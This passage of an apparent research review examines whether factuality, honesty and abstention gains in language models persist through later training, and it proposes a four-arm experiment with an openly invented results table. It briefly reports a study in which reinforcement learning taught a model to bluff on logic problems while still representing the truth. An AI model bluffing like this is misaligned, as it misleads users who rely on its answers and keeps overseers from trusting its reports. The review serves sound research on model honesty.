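| Verbose, then coherent (HelpSteer2) | 86.1 | 80.1 | 45.3 | 83% | 96% |
| Coherent, then verbose (HelpSteer2) | 66.0 | 57.0 | 51.2 | 44% | 36% |
| Harmless, then helpful (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 95.6 | 95.9 | 73.5 | 101% | 49% |

In the HH-RLHF data, the earlier helpfulness training still adds as much after harmlessness training as it did at first, compared with a control trained only for harmlessness. The model seems to lose two thirds of its helpfulness gain during harmlessness training, but that training alone lowers helpfulness to 38.1. In the PKU-SafeRLHF data, the model's harmlessness doesn't fall, but its advantage over a model trained only for helpfulness has halved, partly because scores near 96 have little room to rise.

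The loss of coherence is the most worrying result for factuality tuning. Only about a third of the gain remained after the model learned to prefer more verbose answers, a preference that general helpfulness training also tends to teach. The honesty results are more hopeful, since training for honesty and then for instruction-following raised the honesty margin, a measure of how strongly the model favours the better answer, from 5.3 to 13.1. All these tests use fixed pairs of answers, so they don't show whether the model's own answers became more or less accurate.

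Bhandari and colleagues also found that the updates for the second goal were nearly perpendicular to those for the first. A small update for one goal should then barely affect the other, which suggests that the losses come from drift over many updates rather than direct conflict at each step. A short later stage with a low learning rate might therefore keep more of a factuality gain than a long one.

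### Abstention after reasoning training

A model that has learned to say "I don't know" can stop doing so if later training never rewards it. Most training on mathematics gives "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer, so it rewards guessing, as do the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticize.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, used PPO to train four open models on competition problems, with an instruction to reply "I don't know" when necessary. After training, all four declined unanswerable questions less often. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30 percent of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8 percent afterwards. None of the models had been through factuality tuning, so the experiment doesn't show whether reasoning training also weakens caution that was deliberately trained.

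Making a tenth of the training problems unanswerable largely prevented the loss. Another model rewrote these problems, for instance by removing a key number, and only "I don't know" earned the point. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then declined to answer 85 percent of the unanswerable word problems and 99 percent of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. Its accuracy on grade-school mathematics was 85 percent, compared with 90 percent after standard training. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, hardly improved until unanswerable problems made up 30 percent of the data.

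The result for factual questions calls for some caution because all the answerable test questions were mathematics problems. A model that declined nearly every factual question would have scored just as well. The model also earns no reward for declining an answerable question, even one it can't answer correctly, so the training teaches it to detect faulty questions rather than gaps in its own knowledge.

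The kind of later training seems to matter a lot. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested a Llama 3.1 model at successive stages of Tülu, an openly published training recipe. On most kinds of question, abstention tended to improve during supervised training and DPO, then fell after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. On questions with missing context, however, abstention fell sharply during supervised training. The benchmark also found that reasoning models abstained 24 percent less on average than comparable ordinary models, but *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that this figure comes from only two pairs of models.

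A model that stops admitting ignorance after later training may be easy to correct. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025), supervised training on HotpotQA made a model much less likely to admit ignorance, but about 60 training updates on honesty data restored much of this behavior. A probe of the model's hidden states could still identify which questions were beyond its knowledge. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) likewise found that a model still represented the truth after reinforcement learning had taught it to bluff on logic problems. A short round of honesty training afterward might therefore take less effort than protecting abstention throughout later training.

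Another option is to reward both answers and abstention. *Abstain-R1* (2026) did this, and during reinforcement learning its model abstained more often on unanswerable questions while becoming more accurate on answerable ones. But in *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), which tested questions about dates and time periods, reinforcement learning improved abstention on the easier set, while on the harder set the model answered many questions it should have declined.

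### Where to put the factuality stage

*AbstentionBench* suggests that the final stage of a typical training recipe is the riskiest for abstention. According to *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), developers of reasoning models usually start with supervised training, sometimes add DPO, and finish with reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose training ends this way, using only prompts whose answers a program can check. Developers could add short factual questions to such a stage fairly easily, but biographies fit less well because they have no single correct answer and checking them requires a search for evidence.

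Tuning for factuality last avoids the risk that later training could weaken the gains. Tian and colleagues used this order when they tuned Llama-2-Chat, which had already been through RLHF. All five methods that Amatya and colleagues retrained also use the factuality reward in the final round of reinforcement learning or preference training. This order may explain why there is so little evidence on whether the gains survive further training, since researchers usually test a model when its training ends.

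In this order, factuality tuning could undo some of the earlier helpfulness training. It may also have less varied answers to learn from. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) measured the probabilities of the first word or word fragment in answers from two model families, including Tülu 3, and found that each stage of training made them more concentrated. If a model gives nearly the same answer every time, its samples differ little in accuracy, which makes it hard to build preference pairs from them.

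Training on several goals at once avoids having to choose an order. FLAME does this in its DPO stage, and Wang and colleagues do it with reinforcement learning on trivia, mathematics and long answers. Neither study compares its mixture with training on the same data in separate stages, so it is unproven that mixing works better than a well-chosen order.

### A four-arm experiment

Four copies of one model would be enough for a direct comparison. The first would receive only general training, the second factuality tuning and then general training, the third the same stages in reverse order, and the fourth both kinds of data mixed together. The last three would use the same data and the same number of updates. The experimenter would also test the starting model and a copy of the second model saved after its factuality stage, because calculating $R$ requires both scores.

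The numbers in this table are invented. The win rate is against the model with general training only.

| Training | Biography precision | Correct / wrong claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50% | 15.0 / 15.0 | – |
| Factuality only | 62% | 15.5 / 9.5 | – |
| General only | 46% | 18.4 / 21.6 | 50% |
| Factuality, then general | 54% | 18.9 / 16.1 | 49% |
| General, then factuality | 60% | 16.8 / 11.2 | 41% |
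| Mixed | 57% | 18.2 / 13.8 | 48% |

Factuality tuning gains 12 points by itself. After general training, the model with factuality tuning scores 8 points higher than the one without, so

$$R=\frac{54-46}{62-50}=\frac{8}{12}\approx 67\ \text{percent}.$$

Comparing the final score with the starting model's would show only 4 of the 12 points kept, or 33 percent, because it would count harm that general training causes anyway as a loss of the factuality gain. The share kept also depends on the measure: factuality tuning removes 5.5 wrong claims per biography whether measured before or after general training, so by that count the model keeps the whole gain.

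In this example, putting factuality tuning last gives the most accurate biographies but lowers the win rate by nine points. Mixing lowers precision by three points compared with that order but recovers most of the lost helpfulness. A developer of a medical assistant might still prefer to put factuality tuning last.

$R$ is a ratio of two differences, so it is less certain than either. If the 12-point and 8-point gains each have a standard error of 1.5 points and their errors are independent, the standard error of $R$ is approximately

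$$\frac{1}{12}\sqrt{1.5^2+(0.67\times 1.5)^2}\approx 0.15.$$

The 95 percent interval then runs from about 37 to 96 percent, too wide to distinguish a gain that mostly fades from one that almost entirely lasts. A useful experiment would need enough biographies, repeated training runs, and an original gain large enough to measure well. It should also repeat the general stage with human-written answers, with preference pairs, and with mathematics problems, since these seem to put different parts of the gain at risk.
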